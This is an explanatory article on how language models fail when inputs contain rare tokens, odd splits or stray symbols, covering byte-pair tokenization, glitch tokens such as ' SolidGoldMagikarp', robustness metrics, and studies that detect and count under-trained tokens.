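# Model durability against unusual token combinations

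## What does durability mean for a language model?

The durability of a language model is the degree to which its answers stay true and follow the instructions when the input contains something unusual that doesn't change the task. A language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The unusual element may be a rare string from a database, two characters that seldom appear side by side, a run of nonsense, or a row of stray quotation marks. If a question about the capital of France contained any of these, a person would still answer Paris, and language models usually do too. When a model doesn't, the cause can be how software splits the text before the model receives it.

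"Durability" is not an established technical term for language models. Researchers usually discuss the subject as robustness, but they do not agree on what that word covers either. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, count the lack of standardized definitions among the field's main problems because it makes studies hard to compare. Their own working definition is broad and includes fairness, resistance to attack, and tolerance of typing errors. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines robustness more narrowly as the ability to give accurate and relevant responses to text that contains natural language perturbations. A perturbation is a change to the input that should not change the correct answer. Durability is closer to this narrower definition, but it also includes following instructions and handling input that is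 not natural language.

Durability can also mean that a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who has a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a conference paper, uses the word this way, and *TamperTest* calls the same property tamper resistance. Fine-tuning changes the model, while an odd token changes only the input, so a good result on one gives no assurance about the other.

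Durability applies only to edits that leave the task the same. If an edit deletes the word "not" from a question, the right answer changes, and a model that changes its answer has behaved correctly. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) therefore accept an edit in *Brittlebench*, a test from Meta's research laboratory, only if it keeps the expected answer and removes nothing that a solver needs. They had a language model judge 100 samples for each pairing of test and edit. Three human experts checked a further sample for the riskiest edits (typing errors, deleted small words, and words run together or broken apart). All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. They call the opposite of durability brittleness.

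### What a model reads

Before text reaches the model, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single bytes. It replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing faulty tokens, lists vocabularies ranging from 32,000 entries for Mistral-7B to 262,144 for Google's Gemma 4. The model uses each token's number to look up its embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of numbers, set during training, that represents the token inside the model. All later computation starts from these lists, and two strings that look almost alike on the page may have quite unrelated ones.

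Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes briefly. BPE starts with a collection of text split into bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, merges the pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and repeats. This produces an ordered list of merges. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in that order, so the same text always produces the same tokens.

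Take the word "cat" with the space before it, which tokenizers of this kind commonly attach to the word. An underscore stands for the space. Suppose that the tokenizer has learned three merges in this order: a + t, c + at, space + cat. (The order is invented; real lists run to many thousands of merges.) The split then goes as follows:

1. The tokenizer starts from single characters: `_ / c / a / t`
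2. It merges a and t: `_ / c / at`
3. It merges c and at: `_ / cat`
4. It merges the space and cat: `_cat`

The model receives `_cat` as one number, but the vocabulary also contains its pieces, so other sequences of tokens can spell the same text. The four characters have three gaps between them, and each gap can be either cut or left whole, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible splits if the vocabulary contains every fragment: `_cat`, `_ / cat`, `_c / at`, `_ca / t`, `_ / c / at`, `_ / ca / t`, `_c / a / t` and `_ / c / a / t`. A text of n characters has at most 2 to the power n − 1 splits, so a phrase of 20 characters has up to 524,288. The split that the tokenizer normally produces is called the canonical tokenization.

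*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) defines the ideal formally. Let T(x) be the set of all token sequences that decode to the text x, and let f be the model. The model has tokenization invariance if f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any two sequences t₁ and t₂ in T(x), so that its behaviour depends on the text and not on how the text is split. A language model's design doesn't guarantee this, since training consists almost entirely of canonical splits. When Zheng and colleagues gave three chat models randomly chosen splits across 20 tests, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. English is a favourable case, however. Across 27 languages, Ghosh and Jyothi measured an average loss of 23.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, with larger losses in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces.

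A model can perform better with a split other than the canonical one. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the same digits from the right, as in 1,000,000, the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Users don't choose how their text is split into tokens, but an extra space can change the split, and so can a developer who prunes or replaces the vocabulary after training. Merges also depend on one another. Tang and colleagues found that in Qwen3.8-27B, the word "Infrastructure" is built from the fragment "rastructure". When the merge for that fragment was deleted, the word split into three tokens, and the model failed a simple test on a word it had handled before.

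Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers usually train the tokenizer separately, on a smaller collection of text than the model. A string can therefore enter the vocabulary but hardly ever occur in the model's training. BPE can also leave behind incomplete tokens, because many characters outside the English alphabet take up several bytes. These tokens hold only part of a character and cannot be displayed on their own.

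A chatbot also uses a chat template. Before the model receives the user's message, software adds hidden markers that open the user's turn, close it, and open the model's reply. These markers are typically special tokens reserved in the vocabulary. The model then continues from the last marker, as it would with any other text.

These markers also affect how a model responds to oddly split text. Zheng and colleagues gave character-by-character input to base models, which have no conversational training and continue whatever text they receive. One reply began "I aam glade tio hear". Models with conversational training answered the same kind of input in normal prose. To find out why, the researchers retrained a small model several times, leaving out one ingredient of that training each time, and concluded that separating request and reply into distinct turns made the difference. In their explanation,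 both kinds of model understand the split text but treat it as full of misspellings, which a base model imitates and a chat model avoids because it starts a new turn. A good part of a chat model's durability may therefore depend on keeping track of where the user's text ends.

### Hallucinations and instruction failures

One way an unusual input can spoil a reply is by causing a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the input. ACM Queue, a computing magazine, similarly describes hallucination as content that is "factually incorrect or nonsensical". Tang and colleagues give an example in which two prompts differ only by a space. Asked about "fort awesome", a model gave a relevant reply, describing an icon library for web pages. Asked about "fortawesome", which the tokenizer turns into one faulty token, it described a game about building forts, and nothing in the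 wording would have warned a reader that the reply was wrong.

An instruction failure is a reply that does not do what the prompt asked, whether or not its content is true. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses requests such as a blog post of at least 400 words on how to sleep well. A 250-word post fails, even if all its advice is sound. Researchers like such instructions because a short program can count the words without anyone judging the content.

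The two failures, disobeying an instruction and stating something false, can occur separately or together. A model that miscounts the letters in a string has attempted the task but given a false answer. A model that prints a different string when asked to repeat one has disobeyed, and if it adds that this is the string it received, it has also made a false statement. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested the two separately. One set of school mathematics problems included extra, contradictory instructions that left the correct answer unchanged. Another set had no answer, so the correct reply was to point this out, and a confident solution scored zero. All four models in the study had trouble with the contradictory instructions and tended to compute answers to problems with impossible premises. Strictly, an unanswerable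 problem is a new task rather than a perturbation of the old one, so the second result bears more on a model's tendency to make things up than on its durability.

### What sets the failures off

The triggers fall into four kinds. A single token can be faulty, usually because the model rarely or never saw it in training. Two tokens that work well separately can fail together if the combination hardly ever appeared in training text. Meaningless text can draw a confident answer if it has the form of a question. This fits the finding in Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, that models sometimes link a sentence pattern to a topic and respond to the pattern. Stray symbols or an unfinished prompt can turn a model away from the task even when every word of the request is still there.

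Unusual token combinations may reach a model by accident or by design. Land and Bartolo mention both routes, and note that the problem becomes more urgent as models fetch and process outside data on their own. Accidental triggers occur in product names, database fields and identifiers in program code. To find a trigger deliberately, someone runs a program over many candidate strings until one makes the model fail. A successful search proves that a failure exists and may expose a general weakness, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter it. A sample of real user errors does give a rate, though it may be too small to contain the rare input that does the most damage.

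Much published work tests models on randomly generated noise, without searching for the worst case or copying the mistakes people actually make. The rates it reports are specific to that noise and carry over to real use only to the extent that the noise resembles real input.

### Accuracy drop, flip rate and worst-case score

Suppose that a test has N questions, and that a model answers each one in its original form and again after a perturbation. Three measures are in common use:

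- accuracy drop = (number right before − number right after) ÷ N
- flip rate = (number that go from right to wrong + number that go from wrong to right) ÷ N
- worst-case score = (number right under every variant, the original included) ÷ N

In an invented example, a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After a perturbation, it gets 30 of those wrong and 28 of the other 200 right. Its accuracy falls only from 80% to 79.8%, even though 58 answers changed between right and wrong.

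| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 28 | 172 | 200 |
| Total | 798 | 202 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 80.0% to 79.8%, a drop of only 0.2 percentage points, but 58 questions change their result, so the flip rate is 5.8%. Only 770 questions are right both times, so the worst-case score is 77.0%. The accuracy drop is small because gains cancel losses, which doesn't happen in the other two measures. If a is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and b is the share that go from wrong to right, the accuracy drop is a − b, the flip rate is a + b, and the worst-case score is the original accuracy minus a.

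Losses and gains can nearly balance, as 30 and 28 do here, even when there are four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to gain. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern when comparing models with compressed copies of themselves. Accuracy moved by 2% at most, while flips reached 13.6%. The paper explains this by the margin, the gap between the probabilities that a model gives to its best and second-best options. For one large Llama 2 model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the margin averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore overturns wrong answers more easily, and with four options, roughly a third of those overturned become correct. Compression disturbs the model rather than its input, but *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language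 Models* (2026) treats the two as counterparts, since in both, the answers at risk are those that were nearly tied. If odd input leaves the model unable to interpret the question, however, losses will outnumber gains and the drop in accuracy will reveal the damage.

Published flip rates use different definitions. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another; they calculate that including them would raise the figures on multiple-choice tests by another 20 to 40%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, computes a flip rate without reference to the correct answers. In that study, reordering the options changed a closed model's answer about as often as asking again in the same order. Chat models commonly pick their words with an element of chance, so some answers flip even when the prompt stays the same, and a flip rate means little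 without the rate for plain repetition. If the invented model flipped on 4% of questions when asked twice, most of its 5.8% would not be evidence of fragility. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they call their estimate of brittleness an upper bound.

The direction in which an answer changes also matters. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) study models whose user disputes an answer, and object that a single flip rate counts correcting a wrong answer the same as abandoning a right one. A single flip rate for unusual token combinations has the same problem. Someone who has to rely on the model will want the 30 and the 28 reported separately.

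The worst-case score has no such ambiguity, but it depends heavily on the number of variants. If a second perturbation in the invented example made another 30 of the 770 remaining correct answers wrong, the score would fall to 74.0%, though accuracy under each perturbation alone might still be close to 80%. Dong and colleagues use a strict measure like this, reliable@k, in which a model passes an item only if it passes all k versions of the prompt. With ten versions, GPT-5 scored about 78%, a relative fall of 18.3% from its ordinary accuracy of 95.9%. Some of the versions change the request slightly, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450", so the figure reflects more than durability in the strict sense.

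A worst-case score is also hard to estimate without testing the model in question. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) compared which of several equivalent wordings led to each model's worst performance. Models within the Llama family shared a worst wording only 2% of the time.

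## Why can a single token make a model fail?

In the "fortawesome" example above, one missing space made a model describe a fort-building game instead of an icon library. When Tang and colleagues kept the text the same but gave the model ordinary tokens that spell "fortawesome", the model gave the relevant answer again. So the model had learned about the icon library in training, and the single token caused the failure.

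*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The model answered a question about the game studio Nitrome sensibly, but it wrote about curry dishes when the question was missing a space, which made "TheNitrome" a single token. Researchers call a token a glitch token if a stated test shows that it makes a model misread or misreport its input.

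### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

The best-known glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which includes the space in front. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found it by accident after sorting the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share into clusters by their embeddings. They expected the token nearest the centre of each cluster to fit that cluster, because tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together. Instead, the same few odd strings kept turning up, including " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". A web search explained little, so they asked ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it reliably answered "distribute".

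Others had already noticed the token. A user wrote in *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter thread from a few days earlier, that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 gave "distribute" and text-davinci-002 gave "disperse".

Rumbelow and Watkins then tested the whole vocabulary on a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They found about 130 tokens that produced strange replies. Some replies were evasive, such as "I can't hear you". Others contained an unrelated word, a wrong spelling or an insult. For example, "StreamerBot" produced "You're a jerk", and " guiActiveUn" produced "You are a banana". The same prompt could produce different replies even at temperature 0, a setting that should make the model choose the most probable token every time. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors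 determined which one the model chose.

They set aside another 241 tokens as "merely confused". For instance, when asked to repeat "bsite", ChatGPT answered "website". It produced the fragment inside the longer word but not on its own, which suggests that it had read the token well enough.

In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) compared the odd tokens with ordinary text. Each prompt showed three strings copied correctly and then a fourth for the model to copy. None of the three models had been trained to follow instructions, so a pattern to continue suited them better than a request.

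| Model | 85 odd tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models copied random letters and digits about as well as English words. The random strings were probably not in their training data, but the tokenizer splits such strings into short, common pieces, so an unseen string is usually harmless. Problems arise when a string has its own token and that token rarely appeared in training.

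### How a token ends up with almost no meaning

A string can enter the vocabulary yet rarely appear in the model's training data, because developers usually train the tokenizer on separate text. The token " davidjl" is a likely example. Willison (2023) suggests that it comes from a Reddit user, davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. A name that appears beside that many posts is common enough for BPE to merge most of it into one token.

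Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that OpenAI selected the model's training text more carefully than the tokenizer's, and so left out many of the shop databases, game logs and forum threads that the odd strings came from. A commenter on their post counted 99 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary that never occur in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data.

The embeddings of these tokens miss out on training. Every embedding starts as a list of random numbers. At each step, training adjusts the model to predict a batch of text better, and where the model has a separate table for its input, only the tokens in that batch have their embeddings corrected. Land and Bartolo describe what happens to the rest. Their embeddings either stay near their starting values or, if training uses weight decay, shrink towards zero. Weight decay is a routine that makes the model's numbers slightly smaller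 at every step. In its simplest form, an embedding e that never receives a correction follows this rule:

e after n steps = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ × e at the start

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the strength of the decay. If ηλ were 0.00001 (an invented value), 100,000 steps would shrink the embedding to about 37% of its original length. Its direction would still be random, so it would carry no information about the string.

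Training also makes it hard for a model to produce a token that never appears in the training data. To choose the next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Each training step raises the score of the token that actually came next and lowers the others, so the score of an unseen token only goes down. Land and Bartolo explain that the output embeddings of all such tokens move in a similar direction, which lets the model reliably give them very low scores. GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, so the numbers that represent an unseen token when GPT-2 reads it are the result of training GPT-2 not to write it.

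Some tokens get little training even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. BPE builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, and it keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. For example, " TheNitrome" is an intermediate piece of " TheNitromeFan". If the name nearly always appears in full, the tokenizer nearly always uses the longer token, so the shorter one rarely appears in the model's training data.

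Land and Bartolo provide good evidence that under-training is the cause. They compared models that share a tokenizer but were trained on different text. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed their test in GPT-J and Phi-2, which both use GPT-2's tokenizer, but the researchers did not confirm it as faulty in GPT-2 itself. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were built from the same collection of text, and only 10 of 993 suspect tokens failed. In OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other text, 178 of 993 failed. OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo also counted how often each token occurs in it. The counts correlated strongly with measurements of the embeddings, from the rarest tokens to the most common.

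### Why the model substitutes another word

A language model runs the same calculations on every embedding (a list of numbers) it receives, with no built-in step that checks whether the embedding means anything. In a request to repeat a string, every token except the faulty one is ordinary, so the model can begin an ordinary reply, such as "The string is", but it then has to choose the next token.

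The model is unlikely to output the correct token. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post argues that a model's copying mechanism doesn't work on tokens it never had to copy in training. Training has also lowered the correct token's score. Because the probabilities of all tokens must add up to one, some other token gets the highest probability, and the reply continues as fluently as if that token were correct.

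The substitute isn't always random. A user who commented on the follow-up post asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with " SolidGoldMagikarp", and the list began "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide". In *SolidGoldMagikarp and other words that cause buggy behavior with ChatGPT*, a forum discussion, another user asked ChatGPT what the string referred to and got a definition of the verb "distribute". These are single user reports, but they match what Rumbelow and Watkins found. They suggest that the models treated the token throughout as a word meaning "distribute", rather than just miscopying it. The token's embedding may have resembled those of such words, but GPT-3's embeddings were not public, so outsiders couldn't check.

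A model could in principle reply that it can't read part of the message, but it would have to learn that reply from examples, and there are none for a token missing from the training text. Some replies come close by accident. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell "ContainerGap", it answered that the question seemed to contain no string. That was false, but it would at least have alerted a user, whereas the reply "distribute" gives no sign of a problem unless the user already knows the right answer.

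### Five symptoms in seven older models

Li and colleagues made the first systematic study of what glitch tokens do. They tested text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, two Llama 2 chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B, all since replaced by newer models. The seven models use three tokenizers with 182,517 tokens in total. For each token, the researchers asked a model to repeat the string, spell it with hyphens between the characters, and give its length. They ran each experiment five times at temperature 0.

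Researchers collected 7,895 glitch tokens. Three of them independently sorted the faulty replies into types before settling on five symptoms, and their agreement was high (0.90, where 1 is perfect). The table shows each symptom's lowest and highest share of failures across the models.

| Symptom | Example | Share when repeating | Share when spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | "wurden" becomes "werden" | 1.9–27.3% | 26.3–47.4% |
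| Incapacity | GPT-4 declines to repeat an offensive word | 0–1.0% | 0–2.7% |
| Hallucinatory completion | " davidjl" becomes "justice" | 0.8–15.5% | 3.3–18.0% |
| Question repetition | "BundleOrNil" brings back only a phrase from the prompt | 16.2–27.8% | 17.7–35.2% |
| Random characters | "]!=" becomes "]=!=" | 29.7–80.2% | 7.6–46.8% |

When asked to repeat the string, all seven models failed most often by producing random characters. Replacing the string with an unrelated word, the symptom that made " SolidGoldMagikarp" famous, was fairly rare. A user would notice at once if a model repeated the question instead of following the instruction, but a wrong word or a small spelling mistake is harder to spot. Glitch tokens also made replies longer, with an average of 199 tokens compared with 59 for normal tokens.

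The figure of 7,895 needs care because the paper's introduction attributes it to the repetition task, while the methods section defines a token as faulty if the model fails any of the three tasks. By that definition, a model that miscounts the characters in a string has a "glitch token" even if it can read and repeat the string perfectly. The examples also include ordinary words. "Wurden" is a common German verb form, and GPT-3.5-turbo misspelled "hierarchy". GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word looks more like a working safeguard than a misreading. The study therefore includes more kinds of failure than under-training alone would explain.

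### Newer models

OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, less than two weeks after the first post, but an older model that it still offered kept giving the odd replies. People soon found other glitch tokens. In June 2023, Willison noted that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) links to an exploration of two Chinese models, which mistook " Nameeee" for emoji or a mathematical expression.

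Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it answered with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam. He had found the token using gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI had published. The two models share a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so gpt-oss's embeddings can help identify tokens that may cause problems in both.

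About 936 embeddings in gpt-oss were very short, as the simple account of under-training predicts. They belonged almost entirely to reserved markers and to bytes that normal text doesn't contain. But many of the tokens that a user might type were Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, and these had unusually long embeddings. Finke finds this puzzling, because weight decay should have shrunk the embeddings if the tokens had never appeared in training.

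He then asked GPT-5 and its relatives to translate 50 of these Chinese tokens and name their language, four times each. The models recognized some but failed on many others, while Claude 4, the control, was always right. Tokens with more search results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, tended to get more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.448). That fits the idea that a few appearances in training give a token part of its meaning. The Abkhaz word fits too, since the reply preserved its rough sense but not its language. A commenter on the post warned that the length of an embedding reflects several influences and can't settle the question alone.

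For models released in 2026, the best evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who tested ten open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and two versions of Gemma 4. They sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five of these models and set three everyday tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying text exactly, and completing a name in program code. The models failed at least one task on 70.7% of the tokens and answered only 43.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers had picked these tokens because the models failed simpler tests on them, so the figures measure how much damage a glitch token does when it appears, not how often one appears.

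The evidence for the leading closed models is weaker. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they tested neither model. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about a token that repeats endlessly. Such repetition can have causes other than a faulty token. For Claude Opus 5, they cite a LessWrong post titled "Opus 5 glitch text".

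## How are faulty tokens found, and how many are there?

Researchers can look for faulty tokens by checking a model's embeddings for signs of undertraining, or by asking the model to do something simple with a token and checking the reply. Counts of undertrained tokens usually come to 0.1–1% of a vocabulary, while a recent study that checked replies to three simple tasks found 12–20% of tokens faulty. Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers count as a fault.

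### Land and Bartolo's three steps

Land and Bartolo first test the tokenizer alone by turning each token into text and tokenizing that text again. If the original token doesn't come back, it is unreachable, meaning ordinary text never produces it. Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens. This check also exposes configuration errors. Google's Gemma team released a fix after learning that its tokenizer split its own tokens for HTML tags. Land and Bartolo then exclude the unreachable and incomplete tokens, because a program can't easily write test prompts that contain them.

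The second step ranks the remaining tokens by how under-trained they look. If a model has separate input and output embeddings, the researchers rank tokens by the length of their input embeddings, shortest first, because weight decay shrinks embeddings that training never otherwise updates. This signal depends on how the model was trained. The first version of OLMo, for example, used no weight decay, so its unused embeddings did not shrink.

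Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use one table for both input and output. For these, Land and Bartolo rely on the fact that training pushes the output embeddings of unseen tokens in a similar direction. They pick some tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as reserved placeholders or byte values that never occur in valid text. The average of those tokens' output embeddings is the reference vector u:

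u = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) ÷ k

They then compute the cosine distance between u and the output embedding of every token i:

distance = 1 − (eᵢ · u) ÷ (|eᵢ| × |u|)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |u| is the length of u. The distance is 0 if the two embeddings point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and u were (3, 4). A token at (6, 8) would have a distance of 1 − 50 ÷ 50 = 0, which makes it a strong candidate for a faulty token. A token at (4, −3) would have a distance of 1 − 0 ÷ 25 = 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

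The third step tests the most suspicious 2% of tokens by prompting the model. Land and Bartolo use three prompts that make repeating the token very easy. One shows a device copying the same token repeatedly, another asks what the token means after an example in which the answer starts by repeating the phrase, and the last prints the token many times. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and the researchers record the highest probability it assigns to the tested token at any point. They confirm the token as under-trained if that probability stays below 1% on all three prompts.

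This rule is strict. If a model gives the right token a 5% chance on just one prompt, the token isn't counted as faulty, even though the model would probably have printed something else.

Land and Bartolo ran the third step on all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo to see what they missed by testing only the top-ranked 2%. They confirmed 191 faulty tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2% (their summary table lists 178). Testing only the top 2% therefore finds about nine in ten of the tokens that fail the full test, with a fiftieth of the tests.

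Results for some of the other models appear below, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 3.1% | 0.06% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32,000 | 637 | 53 | 8.3% | 0.17% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 15.6% | 0.31% |
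| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 21.9% | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 61.8% | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 82.6% | 1.62% |

Land and Bartolo report that typically 5–50% of the tested tokens are confirmed as faulty, or 0.1–1% of the vocabulary, but several models fall outside these ranges. The method tests at most about 2% of a vocabulary, so it can't confirm more than that. In Qwen1.5 32B, more than four-fifths of the tested tokens failed, so there were probably more among the untested ones. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, but the smaller one has four times as many confirmed tokens, so the tokenizer alone doesn't determine the number.

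The confirmed tokens differ between model families. Mistral's are mostly runs of punctuation that end in a carriage return, an invisible character that marks the end of a line. Gemma's include translations of "stock photos" into several languages. StarCoder2 is a programming model whose developers published the text used to build its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace several long tokens to a single document about the maximum length of names in Java code.

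The test can also wrongly flag tokens as faulty. A model with a strong preference for English may translate a foreign token instead of repeating it. Jamba almost never writes its start-of-text marker, which clearly appeared in training, because the marker only occurs in the input. Land and Bartolo also warn that some tokens that pass their very repetitive prompts still cause trouble elsewhere.

### GlitchMiner's search for uncertainty

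A search based on embeddings can miss a faulty token whose embedding looks normal. The Chinese tokens that Finke found in gpt-oss had unusually long embeddings, for example, so a search for short ones would pass them over. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for uncertainty instead. They expect a glitch token to leave the model unsure what to write next, and they measure this with entropy:

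H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here t is the token being tested, p(v) is the probability that the model gives to v as the next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and log 4, or about 1.39, when it is split evenly between four tokens. The prompt asks the model to repeat a string, and the researchers write the start of the reply, up to the opening quotation mark, so that the next token should be t.

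Measuring the entropy of every token would mean running the model once for each. GlitchMiner saves most of this work with the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how quickly the entropy would change if each number in an embedding changed slightly. The search goes as follows:

1. Start from one token, the pivot, and measure its entropy and gradient.
2. Find the 32 untested tokens with the nearest embeddings, and estimate the entropy of each as H(t) ≈ H(pivot) + gradient · (e of t − e of pivot).
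3. Test the eight tokens with the highest estimates, and measure their true entropy.
4. Make the one with the highest true entropy the new pivot, and repeat.

The estimate is a linear approximation of how entropy changes, which is roughly accurate only over short distances, so the search stays among close neighbours. Wu and colleagues found that larger neighbourhoods generally gave worse results.

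GlitchMiner counts a token as a glitch only if the model's most probable next token differs from the correct one on all three test prompts. It requires all three because a single wording can produce false alarms. This rule is still looser than Land and Bartolo's. If a model gave the correct token a 30% probability and another token 40% on every prompt, GlitchMiner would count the correct token as a glitch, but Land and Bartolo would not.

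Wu and colleagues compared the two searches on ten open-weight models and used their own test to confirm the candidates from both. Among the first 2,000 candidates, GlitchMiner found 980 glitch tokens on average and Land and Bartolo's ranking found 886. GlitchMiner's lead was largest in Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, at 532 against 186. The older ranking was slightly better in Qwen2.5-7B, at 1,893 against 1,839, and in Llama 3.1-8B it was ahead after 1,000 candidates but behind after 2,000. Short embeddings therefore remain a good first guide, and GlitchMiner helps most after the obvious candidates have been checked.

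These figures count successes within a fixed number of tries, so they don't show what share of all faulty tokens either search finds. Some glitch tokens may not leave a model uncertain. ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", and a model that is confidently wrong has low entropy. GlitchMiner would tend to test such a token late, if at all.

### Testing every token in the vocabulary

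With enough computing time, researchers can skip the search and test every token. In their study of older models, Li and colleagues asked the models to repeat a string, spell it and give its length. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a detection method called GlitchQuiz on the same tasks, with more varied prompts. They report that it outperforms earlier detectors.

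In *GlitchPatch*, from October 2026, Tang and colleagues ran the three GlitchQuiz tasks on every vocabulary entry in ten open-weight models. For each token, the model had to repeat the string byte for byte, spell out its characters in the right order, and give its correct length. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any task. The models always chose their most probable next token, so the results should be reproducible.

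The table shows the share of each vocabulary that failed. The first column of results is the published rate, and the next two are calculated from published counts using stricter definitions.

| Model | Failed any task | Failed repetition or spelling | Failed repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.86% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.38% | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12.50% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
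| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.20% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.75% | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14.20% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 15.80% | 12.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.17% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.42% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.50% | 13.8% | 9.6% |

A larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate. Mistral-7B has the smallest vocabulary of the ten, with 32,000 tokens, and the highest rate.

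All three studies tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 or 3.1 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, so comparing their results shows how much the number of faulty tokens found depends on the test. The comparison below is only approximate because the exact model versions differ.

| Test | Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo: probability below 1% on every prompt, top 2% of suspects | 556 | 53 |
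| Wu and colleagues: never the most probable token, first 2,000 candidates | 1,164 | 302 |
| Tang and colleagues: fails repetition, whole vocabulary | 11,733 | 3,058 |
| Tang and colleagues: fails any of three tasks, whole vocabulary | 22,026 | 6,240 |

The rates differ mainly because Land and Bartolo look for tokens missing from training, while Tang and colleagues look for any failure on three tasks. A model can fail at spelling or counting for reasons unrelated to missing training. But this explains only part of the gap, because even on repetition alone, the rates in *GlitchPatch* are several times higher than Land and Bartolo's typical range.

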